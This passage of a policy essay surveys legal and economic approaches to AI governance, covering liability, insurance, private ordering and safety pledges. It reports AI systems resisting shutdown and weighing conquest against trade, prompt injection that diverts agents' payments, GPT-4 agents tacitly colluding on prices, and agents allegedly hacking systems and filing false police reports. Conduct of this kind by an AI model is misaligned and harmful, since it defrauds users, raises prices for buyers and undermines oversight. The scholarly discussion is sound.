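An agent can't sell what nobody clearly owns, and courts are still deciding who owns what in AI. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. A few months before the ruling, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright requires a human author. If an agent writes a report entirely by itself, the agent's user can sell the report but may be unable to stop others from copying it.

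In *Copyright and Agentic Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2025) propose that creators' agents negotiate with users' agents over access, credit and payment. They expect this to lower transaction costs but also to lead to collusion and coordination failures, so they want human institutions to supervise the agents. As with Krier's agents, the law must first settle who holds the right.

Some opponents of AI regulation invoke property rights against it. Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025, and legislators in several other states have introduced similar bills. Under Montana's law, the state may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator. This goes further than Hayek, who asked only whether a general rule's benefits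 exceeded its costs.

Owning a computer has never included a right to harm others with it. Montana's law reflects this by allowing restrictions for public health and safety and requiring a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure. As a state law, it can't stop Congress from regulating.

### Private-law rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting some AI systems own property. They consider future systems that have their own goals and could threaten humanity. Humans could switch such a system off or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack first, and humans have a reason to disable it before it can. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side tries to disempower the other, although both would be better off at peace.

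One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. Each right supports the others. An AI system can't rely on a promise of payment unless a court will enforce it, and the payment is worthless if anyone may take it away. The right to sue protects the system from people who damage what it owns. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, each of which gives both sides something to lose from a conflict. They would cooperate for the same reason as developers in a repeated game, but courts would make their promises more reliable.

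Peace lasts only while trade is worth more to the AI system than attempting conquest. Suppose trade with humans brings it 5 a year, and it values each year at 95% of the one before. Peaceful trade is then worth 5/(1 − 0.95), or 100. If seizing everything would be worth 200 and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should keep the peace as long as its chance of success is below 50%. But property rights let it accumulate wealth, computing power and allies, which may push that chance above 50%. Growing ability could also make human goods and services less valuable to it. Salib discusses related worries about comparative advantage and war in the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). The rights might therefore keep the peace while AI systems are fairly weak but make conflict more dangerous later, unless other rules limit what the systems can accumulate.

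Argentina's government has proposed something similar for commercial reasons. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill for "non-human corporations" that would be run by AI agents and need no human shareholders. Even the most autonomous type would need a human representative, and a human founder with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive has no money to lose and no body to imprison (Pearson, 2026, *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*). Giving the AI money would answer the objection that it has none to lose.

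El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the government decided in August to change the bill's rules on automated companies after several weeks of objections. In September, experts were still warning that the plan would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

AI agents could have legal duties without having legal rights. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that an AI system can't strictly break the law today, because the law places duties only on persons. He would give agents legal duties without making them persons, so that developers could build agents that refuse to break the law for their users. This wouldn't settle a conflict between humans and AI systems, but it would give an agent a legal standard to follow without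 letting it hold money of its own.

### Experiments with populations of agents

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 or more language model agents play a naming game. A program paired agents at random, and each picked a name from a list. A pair scored points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds, and none could see the whole group. With all four models in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, the group settled on a single name without central direction.

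This convention is a spontaneous order in Hayek's sense, though of the easiest kind. As with language, nobody gains by breaking it, so it needs no property, contracts or courts. A more troubling result is that groups chose one of two names far more often than chance would explain, even when agents tested alone showed no preference between them. A safety test on a single agent could therefore miss a tendency that appears only in a group. A committed minority could also switch the whole group to another name, although the size it needed varied greatly between models.

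Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models' training data probably included descriptions of the naming game and that the models were repeating its known outcome. Ashery and his co-authors replied that this wouldn't explain why the dynamics differed between models. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current models.

A spontaneous order can also harm customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and nobody told them to collude. In the basic version of this market, each item costs $1 to make. Competing firms would charge about $1.47, while firms acting as a monopoly would charge about $1.92 and earn roughly 50% more. The agents quickly settled above the competitive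 price. Prices fell when the researchers reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, but they stayed above the competitive level. In their written plans, the agents often mentioned avoiding a price war.

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is far behind current models, but the effect doesn't depend on language models. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found it in 2020 with much simpler learning programs in the same kind of market. Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between rivals, and these agents made none. Their plans did adjust to each other, which is what Hayek meant by order, but buyers paid higher prices as a result.

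*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) comes closest to the teacher's purchase. Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants and home repairs among agents for 300 businesses. The agents searched, exchanged messages, made offers and paid. When the search tool showed them the right businesses, the best models got customers close to the best possible result. But they tended to take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product, so businesses in such a market would do better to invest in speed than in quality.

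The researchers also let some businesses cheat, with fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the cheating businesses when the hidden instructions were strong enough. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Gray Swan's recent scores suggest that some newer ones are much better at resisting hidden instructions. However, cheating spread in Vaid's 2026 experiments, which shows that group effects haven't disappeared.

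## Courts, liability and insurance

A person harmed by an AI system can sue even if no regulator acted beforehand. Depp, Marinho, Thierer and the other opponents of new AI rules would keep the courts, and they expect the threat of damages to make developers careful. Lawsuits can also help people whom market discipline doesn't protect, because a victim doesn't have to be a customer to sue. But the strength of the threat depends on the victim's chance of proving the case and the developer's ability to pay.

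### Dickinson's trust in general rules

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the general rules of property, contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs) already cover most of what a new technology can do. These rules apply whatever tool is used, so robbery with a 3D-printed gun is the same wrong as robbery with a sword. Courts have extended conversion, the old tort of taking another person's goods, to digital property. On contracts, Dickinson cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who thinks Roman law would still work with minor updates.

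Dickinson's first AI example is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No libel law mentions chatbots, but publishers could already be liable for words they did not write. In 1983 a Georgia court heard a case about a phone book that had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". He argues that, by the same logic, an AI developer is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the developer keeps publishing it after learning of it.

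Dickinson distrusts special statutes partly because of what happened with elevators. Courts first applied the ordinary duty of care, and then legislatures added detailed rules. Minnesota required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than about two miles an hour. Dickinson thinks such laws soon go out of date, are hard to repeal, and favor the large companies that help to write them. He notes that the small social network Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi when the state required platforms to verify users' ages.

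The elevator laws are a good warning against writing details into a statute, but they don't show that advance regulation fails. The legal treatise Dickinson cites also lists statutes requiring safety clutches and automatic doors, which sound sensible. Today's elevators must meet detailed safety codes that states have written into law, and they are very safe.

### Negligence, strict liability and causation

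Most injury claims allege negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. If a precaution costs *B* and would prevent a loss of *L* that has probability *P*, leaving it out is careless when:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Following industry custom is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them. A court could similarly decide that every AI developer tests too little. This gives courts an advantage over voluntary standards, which usually follow what companies already do.

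Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to blasting, for example, and to products with manufacturing defects. If the alleged defect is in the product's design, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which comes close to proving negligence.

Dickinson concedes that fault can be hard to find in a neural network. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause may be the code, the training data or several systems acting together. He offers a menu of solutions:

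- Courts could apply true strict liability to AI systems that cause physical injury.
- They could presume carelessness when an accident doesn't normally happen without it, a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*. It helped people who sued Toyota over sudden acceleration, even though their expert couldn't identify the software bug.
- They could adopt the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's test, which treats an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task.
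- They could change nothing and leave victims to rely on their own insurance.

The last option would compensate people who have insurance but give the developer no reason to fix the fault. Depp rejects strict liability and wants the law to be much easier on developers than the first option would be. Two writers who both say existing law is enough can therefore mean quite different laws.

Even under strict liability, victims must prove causation, usually by showing that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of people who suffer a certain injury each year from 200 to 300. It has caused 100 injuries, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it harmed any given victim is only one in three, so all 300 lose in court and the developer pays nothing. If the chatbot raises the number to 500, that chance is 60%, and the developer may have to pay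 all 500 victims, including the 200 it didn't harm.

### Shavell on when liability works

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard comparison of courts and regulators in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more about their risks and precautions than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precaution to them. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only when somebody has suffered harm, while a regulator has to supervise every company. Advance regulation does better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might not sue because the harm appears years later, is spread thinly over many people, or can't be traced to the company that caused it.

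These considerations give different answers for different harms from AI:

| Shavell's question | A chatbot harms its user | A model helps someone start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer knows the model, and governments may know more about pathogens |
| Can the company pay? | Usually | No |
| Will victims sue? | Often, if they or their families find the conversations | Perhaps not, because nobody may trace the attack to a model |
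| Which is cheaper to run? | Probably liability | Probably liability, though a regulator would have only a few developers to supervise |

Shavell thought society could use regulation and liability together. A regulator can set a minimum standard, and liability can encourage companies to do more where they know of risks the regulator missed. He therefore thought that complying with a regulation should not by itself free a company from liability. Depp's worry that federal approval can take away a victim's right to sue is a good objection to regulation that blocks lawsuits, and Congress could meet it by writing a law that preserves them.

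### A company that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a $30 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points. It would save an expected $50 million:

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The precaution is worth taking, and omitting it would be negligent under Hand's formula. But a company with only $10 billion to lose disregards damages beyond that amount, so it counts only $5 million of the benefit and declines to spend the $30 million. It would need at least $60 billion at stake to find the precaution worthwhile.

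Strict liability doesn't solve this problem and can make it slightly worse. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so the precaution removes its whole 0.1% risk of liability. The company would then need only $30 billion at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile, assuming a court could identify the missing precaution afterwards.

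A company that could pay the full $100 billion may also decline if it thinks victims have less than a 60% chance of winning, because it would then count less than $30 million of the benefit.

Some developers have far more than $10 billion to lose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars and could pay for a $100 billion disaster. Smaller developers could pay less, and some harms would exceed what any company could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A worse pandemic might leave no working courts to award damages.

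### Deaths and self-harm after chatbot conversations

The best-known lawsuits over harm from AI concern people who died or hurt themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, that product liability doesn't cover a service, and that Garcia had not shown the company owed a legal duty (reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). As Futurism explains, technology companies generally prefer courts to see their creations as services. Character Technologies didn't rely on the statutory immunity that protects internet platforms from suits over their users'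 posts.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to the Daily Journal. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Because the case settled, no appeals court ruled on either question, and one trial judge's preliminary decision doesn't bind other courts. Hasnas expects judges to improve the law by trying out rules in one dispute after another. A company that settles the cases it is most likely to lose can delay that process for years.

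*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how hard it can be to prove causation. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him and became his suicide coach (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The chat records give the court far more evidence than most cases of this kind offer, but they can't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

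In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Raine* is one of them. Five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that on December 1 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

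### State attorneys general, shootings and rogue agents

States are also suing OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 new complaints filed on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI mainly of making unfounded safety claims, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

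These suits support Dickinson's view that existing law can reach new technology, since states can use general consumer protection law against a chatbot. They also weaken the common complaint that state AI laws will subject developers to a patchwork of rules, because suits under existing law can produce a patchwork too. Counting Florida, which sued in June, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims and may reach different answers. In April a federal judge also refused to pause a suit over two deaths because the parallel state cases would not settle every claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

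Victims who never used the chatbot have a harder time holding its developer liable. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven suits against OpenAI (Michigan Public 2026). The families say OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but never reported her to the authorities. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

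The common law has long held that people generally have no duty to protect strangers from another person's crime. There are some exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, California's supreme court recognized that a therapist whose patient threatens somebody has a duty to protect the person threatened. Courts may extend this exception to AI developers, but until they do, the outsiders whom market discipline helps least will also have some of the weakest legal claims.

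In November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court for an order to prevent further harm from AI, instead of damages. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California's general law on unfair business practices. It lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university library, and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. If the groups win, a judge with no technical staff will have to decide what the five companies must do to prevent such harm, which is much the same job that opponents of regulation don't want an agency to do.

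### Speed and deterrence

The courts have been slow compared with AI development. Garcia reached a settlement almost two years after her son's death. The Raines' suit had been pending for 15 months at the start of December. Many of the coordinated claims are about the design of GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs. OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models.

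But lawsuits can change behavior long before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while Garcia's case was still pending. Both companies also faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a new California law on companion chatbots, so the lawsuits were not their only reason to make these changes.

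These are also relatively easy cases for liability, because each has an identifiable victim, a known product and a written record of the conversations. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may not know which product was involved or have any record of the conversations, particularly if the attacker ran a downloaded model on their own machine.

### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has tried to make liability work for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, and punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. The punitive damages would make the developer pay for the risk of a disaster that could never reach court.

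In the earlier example, the company ignored $90 billion of the possible $100 billion loss, so it left $45 million out of its calculation. Suppose the same weakness also causes accidents that do $10 million of damage, and the precaution would cut the chance of one by half a percentage point. Punitive damages of $9 billion for such an accident would make up the difference:

0.005 × $9 billion = $45 million

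The company now counts the full benefit and pays for the precaution. But the remedy works only if the smaller accidents are common enough. If the precaution cut the chance of such an accident by less than a quarter of a percentage point, even the threat of losing all $10 billion wouldn't persuade the company to pay for it. Weil's proposal therefore does little about disasters that happen without smaller accidents first.

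The award in this example is also 900 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. Juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Someone who thinks officials lack the knowledge to regulate AI should have the same doubts about jurors. Jurors would, however, know about one real accident and could hear experts from both sides.

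### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear pool

Governments could instead require developers to carry insurance, as most US states require of drivers. In the example, the law would have to require $60 billion of cover. An insurer that could check whether the company had taken the precaution would then charge $30 million less if it had, just enough to pay for the precaution. If the insurer couldn't check, it would charge the same premium either way, and full insurance could make the company less careful because its own money would no longer be at risk.

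No single insurer would offer anything like $60 billion. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, which Congress addressed in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator of a large reactor buys as much private insurance as the market offers, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total around $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and commits Congress to consider what to do about any further losses.

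The system has paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but a much worse accident could lead to claims larger than it can pay. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensating victims of the Fukushima disaster would cost nearly 8 trillion yen, then about $70 billion.

A similar pool for AI would compensate victims better than it would deter developers. Suppose six developers each promise $10 billion, so that victims of a disaster could collect $60 billion instead of $10 billion. The company deciding on the $30 million precaution still has only its own $10 billion at stake, so the precaution still saves it an expected $5 million. The other five together would save an expected $25 million if it took the precaution, which gives them a good reason to inspect it and complain. Nuclear operators have a similar interest in one another's safety, and after Three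 Mile Island they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

The Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear reactor operators to carry liability insurance, and no reactor may run without a federal license. Opponents of regulation therefore can't treat the act as an alternative to a regulator.

### What insurers cover

Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Businesses whose insurers don't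 adopt an exclusion may still have cover under ordinary policies that don't mention AI.

Other insurers sell cover for AI risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold guarantees that pay out when a model does worse than its maker promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 for losses from AI errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded to insure AI agents, combines its policies with a safety standard and audits.

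These policies are small compared with the possible losses. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was far lower. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have sometimes made their customers much safer. From 1835, mutual insurers owned by New England mill owners inspected members' factories, charged careful members less, and later pressed members to install sprinklers. More recently, after a wave of ransomware claims, cyber insurers began requiring customers to protect their accounts with more than a password. But in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that such successes are less common than enthusiasts suggest, because insurers often find it cheaper to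 raise prices or exclude a risk than to reduce it.

Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who favor licensed private verifiers for AI, make the more basic objection that insurers can't regulate AI until the law has set standards of liability, because they don't know what they would have to pay for. If a model may cause $100 million of harm and courts might make its developer pay for 10% to 70% of it, a fair premium could be anywhere from $10 million to $70 million. Insurers also don't know which precautions to demand when no court has decided what reasonable care requires.

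Their objection is strong for policies that cover harm to other people, but it doesn't apply to all insurance. Munich Re can guarantee a model's performance without waiting for a court ruling because its contract specifies when it must pay. The New England mutuals didn't need liability law because they insured their members' own mills. Insurers may therefore make AI more reliable for customers quite soon, but people outside the contract have to wait for courts or legislators to decide who owes them compensation and how much.

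Settled law wouldn't make insurers care about losses above their policy limits. An insurer that had covered a developer for up to $300 million would expect to save only $150,000 if the developer took the $30 million precaution against a $100 billion disaster, so it would have little reason to insist on the precaution.

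## Rules enforced without the state

Some groups have made rules for themselves and punished cheats with little help from courts, insurers or regulators, sometimes for centuries. These groups are the best evidence that an industry could govern itself. Unlike speakers of a language, the farmers, merchants and ranchers in them could profit by cheating, but most didn't.

### How four groups caught and punished cheats

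The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half the fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce it. On many canals, farmers take water in turn, and the next farmer checks that the last one stops on time. Penalties in long-lived systems usually start small and rise for repeat offenders. Ostrom thought a small fine could persuade someone who had broken a rule in a bad year to follow it again, and could reassure everyone else that the rules were being monitored.

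The economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, through letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could understate the selling price and keep the difference. Merchants wrote to one another constantly about prices and shipments, so they could check what an agent told them. Greif argued that they also punished cheats together. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation. In a 2012 article, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account because traders also used courts and the letters contain few clear cases of collective punishment. Greif defended his reading, but this well-known example remains open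 to doubt.

Lisa Bernstein, a legal scholar, described a more formal system in her 1992 study of New York's Diamond Dealers Club. Members sell valuable stones on a handshake, and when they join they promise to take disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of to court. Violations are easy to detect because a dealer knows when he hasn't been paid and complains. The arbitrators can fine, suspend or expel the offender. If he still doesn't pay, the club posts his name and tells diamond exchanges around the world, which can end his career. Courts still have a role, since a New York judge can enforce an arbitrator's award.

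Another legal scholar, Robert Ellickson, went to Shasta County, California, to see how neighbors dealt with stray cattle, an example Coase had used in his 1960 paper. In *Order without Law* (1991), Ellickson reported that the neighbors mostly ignored the law and often misunderstood it. An owner's legal liability depended on whether the land was "open" or "closed" range, but neighbors thought owners should control their cattle either way. Someone who found a stray called the owner, who usually apologized and fetched it. Neighbors kept a rough mental account of favors and trespasses. An owner who kept letting cattle stray faced gossip, then threats to the animals, and only rarely a claim for money. When a car hit a cow on the highway, though, the driver and the rancher were usually strangers, and they turned to insurers and lawyers.

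### Stringham's case for private governance

The economist Edward Stringham uses such cases in *Private Governance* (2015) to argue against assuming that a court or regulator will step in whenever private dealing might break down. He says public enforcement is often slow, expensive or absent. In seventeenth-century Amsterdam, the authorities banned some forms of share trading and courts would not enforce the contracts. Brokers kept trading anyway, because anyone who defaulted lost future business. London brokers later met in coffeehouses, excluded people who didn't pay, and formed a club that grew into the London Stock Exchange.

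Stringham's most modern example is PayPal. Police could do little about the distant fraudsters who stole from it in its early years, so its engineers wrote software to flag suspicious payments. The company solved the problem faster than the state could have. But PayPal was losing its own money to fraud, so it had more reason to act than a developer whose product harms strangers.

### Dixit on why size matters

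Princeton economist Avinash Dixit modeled the limits of self-enforcement in *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004), using traders spread around a circle. Distant partners offer larger gains from trade, but cheating them is more tempting because news of it is less likely to reach the people a cheat will deal with next. In a small enough circle, all traders can be honest with each other, but beyond a certain size they are honest only with partners close to them. As the circle grows further, the range of honest trade is likely to shrink, because people meet their neighbors less often and have less to lose by offending them. Courts are expensive, so a group may do better without them until it grows large enough to need them.

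A simpler calculation shows the same effect. Suppose a trader gains *g* by cheating once, and the victim can warn *k* of the *N* other members, who then refuse to deal with the cheat. Each round brings every trader a deal worth *v* with a random member. As in the repeated game between developers, δ is the weight a trader gives to the next round's profit. Honesty pays when:

(δ/(1 − δ)) × (*k*/*N*) × *v* ≥ *g*

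With *v* = 1, *g* = 3 and δ = 0.9, the victim must be able to warn at least a third of the group. Someone who can warn 100 people can keep a group of 300 honest, but not a group of 3,000. Online reviews have made it much easier to warn others, which is why strangers can trade on large websites.

### Sternberg's use of Ostrom

Sternberg writes that Ostrom "conclusively disproved" the idea that people must ruin a shared resource unless a government manages it. That is fair, but Sternberg also claims that emergent systems conserve resources better than state regulation does, and Ostrom was more cautious. Ostrom's book also describes failures, including Turkish fisheries with too many boats for the available fish, and she didn't regard communities, markets or governments as a general solution.

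Ostrom identified eight design principles in systems that lasted. They include clear limits on who may use the resource, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that rise with repeated offenses, and governments that recognize the users' right to organize. At Alanya, in Turkey, fishers drew lots each September for fishing spots and then moved one spot along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They left the agreed list with the mayor and the local police, and national law gave fishing cooperatives authority over local arrangements.

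Sternberg also cites groundwater basins, an example that is awkward for her argument. Around Los Angeles, water companies and cities that were pumping too much negotiated limits while suing one another. A court turned the deal into a binding judgment, and an official called a watermaster checked how much each pumped. The users did most of the bargaining, but they did it as part of a court case, and the court could enforce the result.

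Sternberg's own definition of spontaneous order excludes most of Ostrom's cases. She argues that a committee's decisions are not spontaneous, because its members reach them by a designed procedure. She compares a self-policing trade association to a thermostat, which regulates itself but has a designer. By that test, a village assembly that votes on grazing limits and appoints someone to count cows is a made order, and so is the Diamond Dealers Club. Ellickson's ranchers, who developed their norms without a meeting or a rulebook, fit Sternberg's definition much better. Ostrom's work is therefore weak evidence that order forms without anyone designing it, although it is strong evidence for local self-government.

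### AI developers as a self-policing group

Villagers, merchants, diamond dealers and ranchers all had certain advantages that made private enforcement easier. AI developers share only some of them:

| Condition | In the groups that policed themselves | Among leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | The same people dealt with one another for years | Largely met, since a few companies compete over many releases |
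| Known members | Everyone knew who belonged | Partly met, since the large companies are known but users of downloaded models are not |
| Visible conduct | A stray cow or an unpaid debt is hard to hide | Mostly missing, since companies test and train in private |
| Cheap sanctions | Gossip, small fines, refusal to deal | Mostly missing, since developers have little business to withdraw from one another |
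| Harm mainly inside the group | Cheats mostly hurt other members | Missing for the most serious harms |

The small number of leading developers makes it easier to enforce rules without the state, because the problem Dixit identifies in large groups hardly applies to half a dozen companies whose chief executives know one another. But a company that has modified Moonshot's published weights can sell the result without joining any group or caring what its members think.

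Sanctions are a bigger obstacle. A diamond dealer loses little by refusing to trade with a cheat, because other dealers sell similar stones. Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI developers, could refuse to supply a reckless one, but it would lose a lot of revenue. If several companies agreed to cut off a rival, they might also break competition law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The US Supreme Court found the boycott illegal and objected that the guild ran its own tribunals to try and punish offenders. So AI developers may need an exemption to lawfully use the sanction that works best in Bernstein's study.

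Even good private enforcement may not help outsiders. Ellickson expected close-knit groups to develop norms that benefit their members, but warned that these norms could harm everyone else. Nineteenth-century whalers had rules about which ship owned a harpooned whale, which prevented many quarrels, but they had no rule against killing too many whales. AI developers might similarly agree to stop stealing one another's secrets while doing little about risks to the public.

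### The White House and Seoul commitments

AI companies have already tried to govern themselves through public promises. In July 2023, seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting models' abilities and limits. Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using a detailed rubric and only public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

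A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because it may protect its model weights well without disclosing how. But customers and rivals can't punish a broken promise if they have no way to detect it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks by February 2025, and four more signed later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, found twelve published plans and graded them on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not give numerical limits on acceptable risk or say what level of capability would make them pause.

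These criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a company can score low without having broken its pledge. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52%, which suggests the companies could have done much better without inventing anything. The scores measure only what companies wrote, not whether they followed it. Companies can also rewrite their plans, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause.

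AI developers keep making new safety pledges. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. According to the same article, the French safety group CeSIA says the pledge lacks enforcement. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December several developers accepted ten principles named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had invited them to meet.

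### The 2026 framework and a firm that ignores it

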